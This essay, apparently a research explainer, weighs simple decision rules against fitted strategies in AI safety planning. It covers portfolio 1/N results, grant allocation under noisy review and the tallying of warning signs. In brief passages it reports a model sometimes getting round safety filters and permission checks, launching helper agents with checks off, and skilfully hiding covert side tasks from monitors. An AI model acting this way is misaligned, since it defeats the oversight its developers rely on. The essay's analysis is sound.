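# When simple decision rules outperform optimized strategies for AI safety planning

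## Simple rules, fitted strategies and kinds of uncertainty

A decision rule is a procedure for turning information into a choice. Since the 1970s, statisticians, psychologists and economists have compared rules that use very little information with strategies optimized using a statistical model. The simple rules have sometimes performed better on new cases. This matters for AI safety because AI laboratories, funders and governments have to plan using short records, which cover only a few generations of models and come from tests that keep changing.

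A laboratory with test results from eight past models could use a fixed rule to decide how to treat the ninth. It would keep the last model's safeguards and add stronger ones if the new model scored above a preset level on tests of dangerous skills. Or it could build a risk model, using the eight results to estimate how fast capability grows, how capability turns into harm and how much harm each safeguard prevents. It would then choose the release plan with the lowest expected loss.

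Real laboratories use both simple rules and fitted strategies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model in two configurations, relies on several fixed thresholds. One is whether the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model met this threshold but not the next one, which is whether it could replace rare expert talent. It released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5. For cyber misuse, it chose a "wider safety margin", knowing that its filters would still block some harmless requests.

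A few months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic reported a large jump in test scores for Claude Mythos Preview and used a fitted model to examine whether progress was speeding up. According to an outside summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic placed about 300 models on a single capability scale, split the trend over time at one earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A companion page, *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the analyst put the split. A plan for next year's safety work based on that ratio would be very different at the two ends of the range.

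### What counts as simple

A simple rule is a decision procedure that uses little information and estimates few or no numbers from data. A fitted strategy is a plan that scores best in a model whose numbers are estimated from data or expert judgement. A plan chosen using a spreadsheet of experts' probabilities is therefore a fitted strategy, and those probabilities have estimation error (the gap between an estimate from limited data and the true value), just as a regression's coefficients do.

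The main simple rules are these:

- Equal split, or 1/N: give each of N options the same share.
- Tallying: count the signs for and against, each with the same weight.
- Deciding on one cue, or "take-the-best": go through the cues in order of how often each has been right, and decide on the first one that tells the options apart.
- Fast-and-frugal tree: ask a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision.
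- Satisficing: set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it.
- Fixed margin: act at a set distance before the level judged dangerous.

Take-the-best still needs some data to rank the cues. But a ranking is much less to learn than a set of weights and all the correlations among the cues.

Some plans need no precise forecast but are not simple rules. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 ways of coping with uncertainty, including layered defences and designs that tolerate shocks. Many of these are engineering projects that take a team months or years.

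### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How well a fitted strategy can do depends on what people know about the odds. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the distribution of outcomes, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, where they do not. Under risk, people can learn the distribution by calculation, as with dice, or by counting, as with the share of bottles that burst in a champagne factory.

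In AI safety, the closest equivalent to the bursting bottles is a rate measured by monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A developer can estimate next month's rate fairly well from a log that large, as long as people keep using the model in the same way and the monitor catches what it should.

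The same document also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its makers' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. This is Knightian uncertainty, because there is no set of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

Deep uncertainty is harder still. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the American policy research organisation RAND, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities in it, or how to value the possible outcomes. The capability jump of April 2026 is a fair example. Anthropic attributed it to advances by human researchers, while *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that a faster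 trend had begun. The two explanations imply different models of progress over the following year. A government planning for both would also have to weigh delayed benefits against some chance of disaster, and its citizens disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to reduce that chance.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a study of bank regulation, argue that the choice of method depends on which of these categories applies. A rule that drops information can predict better than a model that uses all of it, but only when people do not know the probabilities.

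### Why leaving information out can improve a prediction

Suppose someone fits a model to a sample of cases and then uses it on new ones. The average squared error on the new cases splits into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average over many samples. Variance is how much its answer changes from sample to sample. Noise is the scatter in the cases themselves, which no method removes. A flexible model can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but it also fits patterns that appear in its sample by chance. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance. An equal split has no variance because it requires no estimates.

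Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the point with London's mean daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted polynomials of different degrees to random samples of 30 days. A polynomial's degree limits how many bends its curve can have. A curve of degree 3 has four adjustable numbers and traces a rise to a summer peak and a fall, while a curve of degree 12 has thirteen and also follows the monthly wobbles. Each extra degree brought the curve closer to the sampled days, but the prediction error on the other days of the year fell only until degree 4 and then rose.

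The London readings can't be used to split that error into bias and variance, because nobody knows the true curve behind them. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) therefore uses an invented place whose true seasonal pattern is a known curve of degree 3. An observer there reads the temperature on 30 days, with random measurement errors of variance 4 (a standard deviation of two degrees Fahrenheit). A polynomial of a chosen degree is fitted to these readings, then refitted to fresh samples, and the fitted curves are averaged day by day. The squared bias is the squared gap between this average curve and the true one, summed over the days. The variance is the average squared gap between the individual curves and their average.

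Curves of degree 1 and 2 are biased, since they cannot take the shape of the truth however many samples the observer draws. From degree 3 upwards the bias is zero, and from degree 4 upwards the variance climbs. Degree 3 predicts best, as one would expect. The more telling comparison is between degree 2, which has the wrong form, and degree 10, which can reproduce the true curve exactly. With 30 noisy readings, degree 2 has the lower error. (Aikman and colleagues reprint this result as if the readings were real London temperatures. They are not, and the calculation would be impossible if they were.)

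Suppose the laboratory wants to estimate the average rise in a risk score from one model to the next, and the rises vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Eight models give seven rises. The mean of those rises is an unbiased estimate with a typical error of 10/√7, or about 3.8 points. A figure fixed in advance has no variance, so its error is its distance from the truth. Any fixed figure within 3.8 points of the truth is therefore more accurate, on average, than the estimate. With 100 rises, the fixed figure would have to be within one point.

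*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for weights: equal weights can predict better than estimated ones if the variables' true importance differs by less than the errors in the estimates. The paper also describes double descent, in which models with extremely many parameters can still predict well, so the number of parameters alone is not enough to tell which method will predict better.

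The polynomials in the weather example were fitted without the constraints that statisticians often add. Ridge regression, for instance, pulls a model's weights towards zero, accepting some bias for a larger reduction in variance. This is a form of shrinkage, the practice of pulling noisy estimates towards a common value. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) describes research that treats simple rules as the extreme case of shrinkage, equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, though that research covered only basic rules and simplified problems. If this view is right, a planner can also use moderate shrinkage instead of choosing between a simple rule and an unconstrained fit.

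One principled objection to simple rules is that more evidence cannot hurt. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) notes that Bayesian models, taken literally, predict this, because a correct calculation gives weak evidence little weight. The paper responds that someone unsure how reliable her own weights are has a rational reason to stop after a few good cues. This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Extra evidence is harmless to someone who knows how far to trust it, but a laboratory with eight past models mostly does not know that.

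### The older argument from saved effort

For a long time researchers defended simple rules on other grounds, arguing that gathering and processing information takes time, so people accept slightly worse answers in return for less work. On that view, anyone with free information and unlimited time should use the full model. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote that rules which decide on one attribute at a time "will rarely pass a test of reasonableness". Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that Keeney and Raiffa did not run such a test.

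Later researchers found that some simple rules were more accurate than complex methods. Retail managers, for example, often treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. In a comparison that Gigerenzer and Brighton report, this rule identified inactive customers better than a statistical model that used more information. Dividing money equally among investments has performed about as well as optimised portfolios, and short decision trees have performed about as well as regressions at predicting bank failure.

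The distinction matters more for institutions than for individuals. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* lists three defences of simple rules: they save effort, people can't do anything harder, and sometimes less information gives a better decision. The first two are weak defences for an AI laboratory or a ministry, which can hire analysts and pay for computation, and for which a slightly better decision is worth months of work when the stakes are high. The paper also observes that evolution helped to shape the rules individuals use, while institutions have only learned theirs, so an institution's rule shouldn't be trusted just because it is a rule of thumb. A laboratory that wants to defend a simple rule on the quality of its decisions has to argue that the rule would do at least as well as the fitted strategy even if modelling took no time or money.

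### Five questions to ask of a decision

Whether that argument succeeds depends on the task. Herbert Simon, the economist who proposed satisficing in the 1950s, compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the abilities of the decision maker as the other. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built on this idea in a research programme called ecological rationality, which studies the environments in which a given rule succeeds or fails. These are not always easy to guess. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a greedier version that re-estimates each cue's reliability given the cues already used. Take-the-best did better than the greedier version in one artificial environment and worse in another, although it had no bias in either. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both cases.

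Five questions bring out the features of a task that matter most.

The choice between a simple rule and a fitted model depends partly on how many comparable cases there are for each number the model must estimate. Early work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found that tallying did well against regression when there were ten or fewer cases per cue, the cues overlapped, and the best linear formula explained no more than half the variation. A laboratory with eight past models and four indicators has two cases per cue. It may have fewer comparable cases if the ninth model comes from a new training method and the old ones are a poor guide to it.

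*Is the process stable?* The decomposition above assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When the source changes, more old data does not help. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) compared simple and complex models on data that shifted over time, scoring how well each ranked cases on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On loan records, a logistic regression and a large neural network nearly tied, with worst scores in any period of 0.674 and 0.671. On hospital records, the neural network's worst score was higher, 0.740 against 0.716. The paper still names the simple model the winner on hospital records because its score hardly changed, while the network's fell by 0.194. Someone who cared most about the worst period would have picked the network. Instability is therefore a good reason to distrust a fitted model's past score, but a weaker reason to expect a simple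 rule to beat that model.

*Do rare events dominate the losses?* Aikman and colleagues note that events such as financial crises have few precedents and poorly understood causes. A clean record is weak evidence that such events are unlikely. Eight releases without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 31% per release, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. Nobody believes the chance is that high, but the reasons for rejecting that figure come from outside the record, as would any smaller figure used in a risk model.

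A fitted strategy can start rough and improve when errors show up quickly, because feedback corrects bad estimates and supplies new cases. If a misuse filter blocks too much, for example, users complain within days and the developer can adjust it. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1's filters than from Fable 5's at launch. A funder who backs the wrong research agenda, however, may not find out for years. A badly chosen fixed rule would stay wrong just as long, so slow feedback is a reason to be cautious about the first choice, whichever method produced it.

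*Will others adapt to the rule?* Financial markets respond to forecasts, unlike London's weather, and the models that traders rely on become part of the system they describe. In AI, developers train with the tests in mind and attackers probe the filters. The models may adapt too. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When a threshold is published, people can stop just short of it. A fitted model has more numbers that people can skew in their favor, and Aikman and colleagues mention the worry that banks choose their estimates partly to lower the capital they must hold. A developer that runs its own safety tests could stop just short of a threshold or skew its estimates.

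## Dividing money among safety research agendas

Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide among ten safety research agendas, such as interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, and AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. An equal split gives each agenda $1 million and needs no estimates. Under the fitted strategy, reviewers estimate how much each agenda is likely to achieve, and the funder gives more to the ones they rate highly. The most thorough comparisons of the two approaches come from finance, where investors face a similar choice and researchers can test both approaches on decades of monthly results.

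### Fourteen models against an equal split

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and risk. The calculation requires each asset's average return and the covariances, which measure how much each pair of assets moves together. Investors don't know these numbers, so they estimate them from past returns.

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a working paper later published as *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), compared an equal split with 14 models, including Markowitz's original method and many extensions meant to deal with estimation error. Some extensions shrank the estimated returns towards a common value, some used the covariances but not the average returns, and some banned short sales (negative holdings, created by selling borrowed shares).

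The authors used seven datasets of monthly returns, covering US sectors, national share indexes and other groups of assets. They fitted each model to the previous 120 months, recorded how its portfolio did in the following month, then moved the window forward by a month and repeated the exercise. They scored the results on three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns
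- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio
- turnover, which is how much trading the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures. The Sharpe ratios of the basic Markowitz portfolio show how much of its apparent advantage came from fitting and scoring it on the same months:

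| Dataset | Markowitz, in sample | Markowitz, out of sample | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

DeMiguel and colleagues explain the collapse with an example. Two assets both return 8% a year on average, with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. They are nearly interchangeable, so the best portfolio has half in each. If the investor misjudges the first asset's return as 9%, Markowitz's formula makes each holding proportional to that asset's estimated return minus 0.99 times the other's. That is 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91 for the second. Dividing both by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The portfolio's true return is still 8%, but its volatility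 rises to about 26%.

The model with the best overall ranking on out-of-sample Sharpe ratios guaranteed every asset half of its equal share and allocated the rest to minimize risk, ignoring average returns. It beat the equal split on four of the six datasets with reported results, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

### How much data the fitted portfolio needs

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out when an equal split should win. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns, the equal split has the lower expected loss when

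S*² − S_ew² < N/M

Here S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, S_ew is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the equal split, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side measures what the investor gives up by not optimizing, and the right side measures the loss from errors in the estimated returns, which grows with the number of assets and shrinks with more data.

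If the best portfolio of 25 assets has a Sharpe ratio of 0.20 and the equal split has 0.10, the difference between their squares is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The fitted portfolio then needs more than 25/0.03, or 833 months (69 years), of data to outperform the equal split. With five assets and the same Sharpe ratios, it needs 167 months, or about 14 years. Estimating the covariances as well raises the requirement for 25 assets to about 1,000 months.

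The figure usually quoted from this work, a break-even point of 3,000 months for 25 assets, comes from a calibration to the US stock market in which the best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and the equal split has 0.12. The squares of these ratios differ by only 0.0081, and 25/0.0081 is 3,086. The break-even time is so long mainly because the equal split is already close to the best portfolio. In one simulation, the two ratios were 0.1477 and 0.1447, and the break-even point was 29,227 months. A very long break-even time can therefore mean, as it does in that simulation, that even a perfect forecaster would gain almost nothing by optimizing instead of splitting equally.

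### Objections from other finance researchers

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute the result largely to research design. DeMiguel and colleagues had rescaled each portfolio so that its risky holdings summed to 100%. When positive and negative holdings nearly cancelled, this meant dividing by a number close to zero, and the weight on one world share index swung between −80,009% and +256,461%. They report similar findings when the investor could also hold a risk-free asset. Kirby and Ostdiek found that Markowitz's method often beat the equal split when it aimed for less extreme portfolios, though trading costs could wipe out the gain. They also proposed strategies with little trading, which beat the equal split even when trading costs were high. One of these gives each asset a weight that falls as its estimated variance rises. It is close to a simple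 rule itself, because it needs only one estimate per asset and no covariances.

Other critics objected to the inputs. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, a review of the dispute, Collins describes an argument by Mark Kritzman and colleagues that nobody would use the last five years' returns as a forecast. In February 2009, doing so would have meant expecting US shares to lose 5.66% a year and bonds to earn about 3%. With longer records, or even invented but plausible returns, optimized portfolios beat equal splits. Collins also cites Po-Hsuan Hsu and colleagues (2018), who found that most of the reported wins for optimization disappear after correcting for data snooping, which means trying many methods and publishing the ones that worked.

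Whether optimizing beats an equal split also depends on the market. *Optimal and naive diversification in an emerging market* covers Chinese shares from 1996 to 2016. Some versions of Markowitz's method beat the equal split, with a clearer advantage when there were many assets. The paper's explanation is that Chinese shares were more often mispriced, which gave a fitted strategy more to exploit. After trading costs, only the versions that banned short sales kept their advantage.

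*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original study with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset and measure, but more strategies beat it on at least one. After costs, the basic Markowitz portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on the last dataset in the table above, against 0.19 for the equal split. On US industries, its ratio was 0.06, against 0.22 for the equal split. To choose the better strategy, an investor would have needed to know in advance which kind of market she was in.

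DeMiguel and colleagues presented the equal split as a benchmark for judging other methods, not as a recommendation to investors, and the later studies support that use. A fitted strategy can beat it, especially with limits on its weights, but whoever proposes one should have to show that it does.

### From shares to research agendas

A funder can't give a negative grant, which removes the worst failures. In the two-asset example, an investor who couldn't sell short would put everything into the first asset. Her volatility would be 20%, compared with 19.95% for an even split, so the same misjudgement would barely increase her risk. Funders still face a trade-off between acting on real differences and acting on errors.

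Suppose the true values of the ten agendas vary with a standard deviation of τ, and reviewers' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ. How best to use these estimates depends on how fast returns diminish as an agenda receives more money.

Start with returns that diminish steadily. A grant of size *a* to an agenda of value *v* achieves *va* − *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how quickly extra money loses its effect. With perfect knowledge, the funder would give each agenda its equal share plus (*v* − average)/*c*. If she puts the reviewers' estimates into this formula unadjusted, her expected gain over an equal split, as a fraction of what perfect knowledge would gain, is

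1 − σ²/τ²

This is positive only if τ exceeds σ. When the errors are larger than the real differences, the equal split wins. When σ is three times τ, acting on the raw estimates loses eight times as much as perfect knowledge would gain. (The ban on negative grants would limit that loss a little.)

The funder should shrink each agenda's estimate toward the average before using the formula, multiplying its distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Her expected gain is then always positive, and equals that same fraction of the gain she would get with perfect knowledge. When σ = 3τ, the fraction is one tenth.

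Suppose τ is one point on the reviewers' scale, σ is three points, and each point of true advantage justifies an extra $200,000. If reviewers score one agenda four points above the average, taking that score at face value would raise its grant from $1 million to $1.8 million. After shrinkage, the grant would be $1.08 million. That is so close to an equal split that a funder might reasonably decide the reviews were not worth paying for.

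She can estimate the shrinkage factor by having two independent groups score the same agendas. If their errors are unrelated, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is τ²/(τ² + σ²). With only ten agendas, though, the estimate will be rough.

If every dollar given to an agenda achieves as much as the first, the funder does best on average by giving all the money to the top-ranked agenda, even when the estimates are noisy. The expected gain per dollar over an equal split is 1.54 × τ²/√(τ² + σ²), where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the gain when τ = 1.

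| Rule | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split among all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split among the top five | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Equal split among the top three | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Everything to the top-ranked agenda | 1.09 | 0.49 |

The gain of 0.49 is an average over many such choices. In about three cases out of ten, the top-ranked agenda would be worse than a typical one. A funder who dislikes that risk could back the top three and keep about 70% of the gain.

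The same reviews can therefore justify very different plans. A small foundation that provides a tiny part of an agenda's total funding faces nearly constant returns, so it can follow its ranking. A government institute that pays for most of a field should stay closer to an equal split, because it will run into a shortage of good researchers if it concentrates its money on one agenda.

### The chosen agenda will usually disappoint

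Even when backing the top-ranked agenda is right, the estimate that put it on top is probably too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate may be unbiased, but the highest of several is likely to have a favourable error. If three agendas are equally good, the winner's estimate will exceed its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With ten, the average excess rises to 1.54 standard deviations, so comparing more agendas makes the problem worse.

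With τ = 1 and σ = 3, the winning agenda's estimate will on average be 4.87 points above the mean, while its true value will be 0.49 points above. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change their ranking, so the funder picks the same agenda. But she also has to decide whether to spend the money now or hold it for next year, and an inflated estimate makes her more likely to spend it now. Later she may compare the results with the original estimate and stop funding a team that did as well as anyone should have expected.

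If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking itself becomes less reliable. An agenda nobody understands well has a better chance of reaching the top by luck than one with a long record. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks noisier estimates more.

### How noisy are judgements of safety research?

Baig, Joren and Benton provide some evidence in *TASTE* (August 2026), a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

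The agreement rate gives a rough value for σ. If true values and errors follow normal distributions, two reviewers agree on a pair with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is τ²/(τ² + σ²). Agreement of 53% gives a ρ of about 0.09 and a σ of about 3τ, which is why the examples above use that ratio. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 370 comparisons. The true agreement rate could easily be as high as 58%, which would make σ about 1.7τ. It could also be 50%, which would mean the scores carried no shared information.

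The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among those who reported strong confidence afterwards, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%, which corresponds to a σ slightly below τ. This is encouraging, but it covers only 65 of 353 comparisons. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion did not make the scores more reliable in general, though it seems to have helped identify when a reviewer's confidence was informative. The paper's headline figure of 77% human accuracy comes from 92 pairs chosen partly because one reviewer saw a large gap between the proposals, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on a typical choice.

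Some of the noise looks avoidable. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to a researcher not knowing about earlier work. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for scoring and four for discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. More careful reading would not remove every disagreement, since another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Disagreements in the last group are partly about values, and averaging scores will not settle those.

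A σ of 3τ may be too pessimistic for a funder choosing among whole agendas. All the proposals came from the same model, which had discarded its weaker ideas, so they probably differed less in quality than real agendas do. On the other hand, reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will agree with each other, which can make their judgements look more accurate than they are.

Estimates of reviewer error in ordinary grant review vary widely. *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, 1981) reports that when new reviewers assessed 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which it had funded, their reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. By the same arithmetic as before, this suggests that the error in a panel's combined judgement is about 0.6τ, small enough for even unshrunk estimates to beat an equal split. *Low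 agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. But the institutes had eventually funded all 25, so there were no really weak applications to agree on.

Funders care about results, and agreement among reviewers is only a stand-in for them. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, found that across more than 130,000 grants funded by the same institutes, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for applications scored in the top fifth and found that scores within that group predicted productivity poorly. Reviewers seem able to tell strong proposals from weak ones, but much less able to rank the strong ones.

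Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent, because the error in an average of *n* reviews is then σ/√*n*. With σ = 3τ, a funder would need more than nine reviewers per agenda before allocating by their unshrunk average beat an equal split under diminishing returns. AI models could in principle supply many cheap reviews, but in *TASTE* the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human labels only 60% of the time, and most of the others were indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached that score at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort.

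Models do better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the outcomes and try again. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Choosing before seeing any results remains harder. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed five cheap experiments based on a new paper and then picked one, but there was no evidence that their pick was better than the first one they wrote down. A funder might therefore get more from using AI agents to run small pilot studies in every agenda than from asking them to rank the agendas.

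### What to count as an agenda

To split money equally, a funder first has to decide what counts as one agenda, and that decision can matter more than the estimates. Interpretability gets 10% of the money if it is one of ten agendas, but 36% (five of 14 shares) if the funder divides it into five specialties and leaves the other nine agendas whole. Collins raises the same problem for investors, who have to decide whether two bonds and three stocks make two groups or five assets. Researchers who know that the funder splits equally also have a reason to present one agenda as several.

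The finance results suggest one way to draw up the list. The fitted portfolios that performed better ignored average returns and used the covariances, which are easier to estimate. A funder has no table of covariances, but she can often see which agendas depend on the same assumption. For instance, several methods for monitoring AI systems work only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, so they would all fail if it didn't. She could group agendas that share an assumption, split the money equally among the groups and then divide each group's share among its members.

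For a large funder with reviews as noisy as those in *TASTE*, the sensible plan is to split the money equally across such groups, then make small adjustments for estimated value, shrunk to account for the noise. If the funder can't estimate the shrinkage factor, it could adapt the compromise that did well in DeMiguel and colleagues' test, guaranteeing each group half of its equal share and allocating the rest by judgement. That limits the damage from bad estimates but gives up some of the gain if the estimates are good.

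### Partial lotteries

Some funders deal with noisy reviews by drawing lots. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and the funder chooses among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't decide between applications near the funding line.

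A lottery does not improve the average quality of the winners. In the table above, drawing one agenda at random from the top five has the same expected gain as splitting the money among them. With σ = 3, that gain is 0.23, less than half the expected gain from backing only the first-ranked agenda. A lottery loses less near the funding line, where applications have similar scores and so differ little in expected value.

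A lottery reduces the work of reviewing, since nobody has to rank the middle group. It also stops reviewers' shared tastes from deciding every close case, and it can suit projects that need a minimum budget. If a useful team costs $2 million a year, splitting $10 million evenly among ten agendas gives each only half of what it needs, whereas a lottery can fully fund five.

A lottery can also inform later funding decisions. Because chance decided who got the money, the funder can compare winners with losers to learn what her grants achieved. If she keeps the reviewers' scores, she can also check whether higher-scoring applications did better. With a few dozen grants the results would be rough, and in safety research they might take years, but a funder who always follows the ranking never sees what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

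### If a few agendas hold most of the value

The calculations so far assumed that true values follow a normal distribution, but the value of research may be distributed more lopsidedly. Holden Karnofsky (2016), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Hits-based Giving* that a philanthropist should expect most ambitious grants to fail and a few successes to account for most of the good done.

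When agendas' values are lopsided, a funder should discount good scores heavily but take an extraordinary one seriously. Suppose each agenda has a 5% chance of being worth 10 points and is otherwise worth nothing, and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 3. An estimate of 10 is about 260 times as likely for a valuable agenda as for a worthless one. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, this raises the probability that the agenda is valuable to 93%, so its expected value is 9.3. The shrinkage formula for normal distributions would give 3.8. An estimate of 5 is equally likely for both kinds of agenda, so the expected value stays at 0.5, while the formula would give 2.1.

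That advice is less reliable if reviewers occasionally make huge mistakes, because an extraordinary score may be one of them. Misreading was a common source of disagreement in *TASTE*, so it would be worth getting a second, independent review before moving a large part of the budget.

Past results are also a poor guide when successes are rare. If each grant has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, a funder who makes 20 grants has a 36% chance of seeing no successes. She might then conclude that the whole programme is failing. One early success could also persuade her that a particular agenda is far better than the others.

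If early results can show which agendas are valuable, the funder doesn't have to allocate all the money at once. She could spend $3 million on ten equal seed grants and hold back the other $7 million until the first results are in. That way she supports all ten agendas while her estimates are least reliable and allocates most of the money once she has better evidence. The plan works less well for agendas whose value will become clear only when much more capable models exist, because she would learn little about them from a year of seed funding.

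## Combining a few warning signs into one judgement

Safety teams also have to combine noisy signals, often to reach a yes-or-no decision instead of a budget. If a new model fails one evaluation, passes three others and causes a minor incident in internal use, the team has to decide whether to open a full investigation. It could count the warning signs, check them one at a time, or estimate a weight for each from past models. Researchers have compared these methods on data about patients, students, houses and banks, usually with more past cases than an AI laboratory has.

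### A tree for suspected heart attacks

The best-known fast-and-frugal tree comes from medicine. In 1997 Lee Green and David Mehr described one for doctors deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needs intensive care:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a raised ST segment (one stretch of the trace of each heartbeat)? If yes, send the patient to intensive care. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the main symptom? If no, send the patient to normal care. If yes, go on.
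3. Does the patient have any other symptom from a short fixed list? If yes, intensive care. If no, normal care.

A patient with a raised ST segment goes to intensive care whatever the other answers would have been. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of all the signs into a probability. Aikman and colleagues report that the tree can assign patients more accurately than a logistic regression that uses all the information.

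### Twelve invented AI models

The table lists twelve invented AI models and five possible warning signs. "Failed test" means the model took a forbidden action in a controlled evaluation. "Breach" means a red team (testers who attack the model on purpose) got past its safeguards. "Incident" means there was trouble during internal use. "High skill" means the model scored above a preset level on a test of dangerous skills. "Odd reasoning" means the model's written reasoning did not match its actions. Investigators later found a serious fault in models 1 to 6 and none in the others.

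| Model | Failed test | Breach | Incident | High skill | Odd reasoning | Signs | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | 4 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 4 | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | 3 | yes |
| 5 | – | – | yes | yes | – | 2 | yes |
| 6 | yes | – | – | yes | – | 2 | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | 3 | no |
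| 8 | – | – | yes | – | – | 1 | no |
| 9 | – | – | – | yes | – | 1 | no |
| 10 | – | – | – | yes | yes | 2 | no |
| 11 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| 12 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | no |

To build a tally, the team decides which way each sign points and how many signs are enough to flag a model. With a threshold of two, the tally catches all six faulty models but also raises false alarms on models 7 and 10. Raising the threshold to three leaves only one false alarm but misses models 5 and 6.

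Take-the-best compares two options, so the team could use it to decide which of two models to investigate first. It ranks the signs by validity. To calculate a sign's validity, we take the past pairs in which only one model showed the sign and find the share in which that model was the faulty one. The twelve models make 36 pairs of one faulty and one sound model. Only the faulty model failed the test in 25 of these pairs, only the sound model failed in one, and both or neither failed in the other ten. The validity of a failed test is therefore 25/26, or 96%. Validity is 91% for a breach, 83% each for incidents and high skill, and 71% for odd reasoning.

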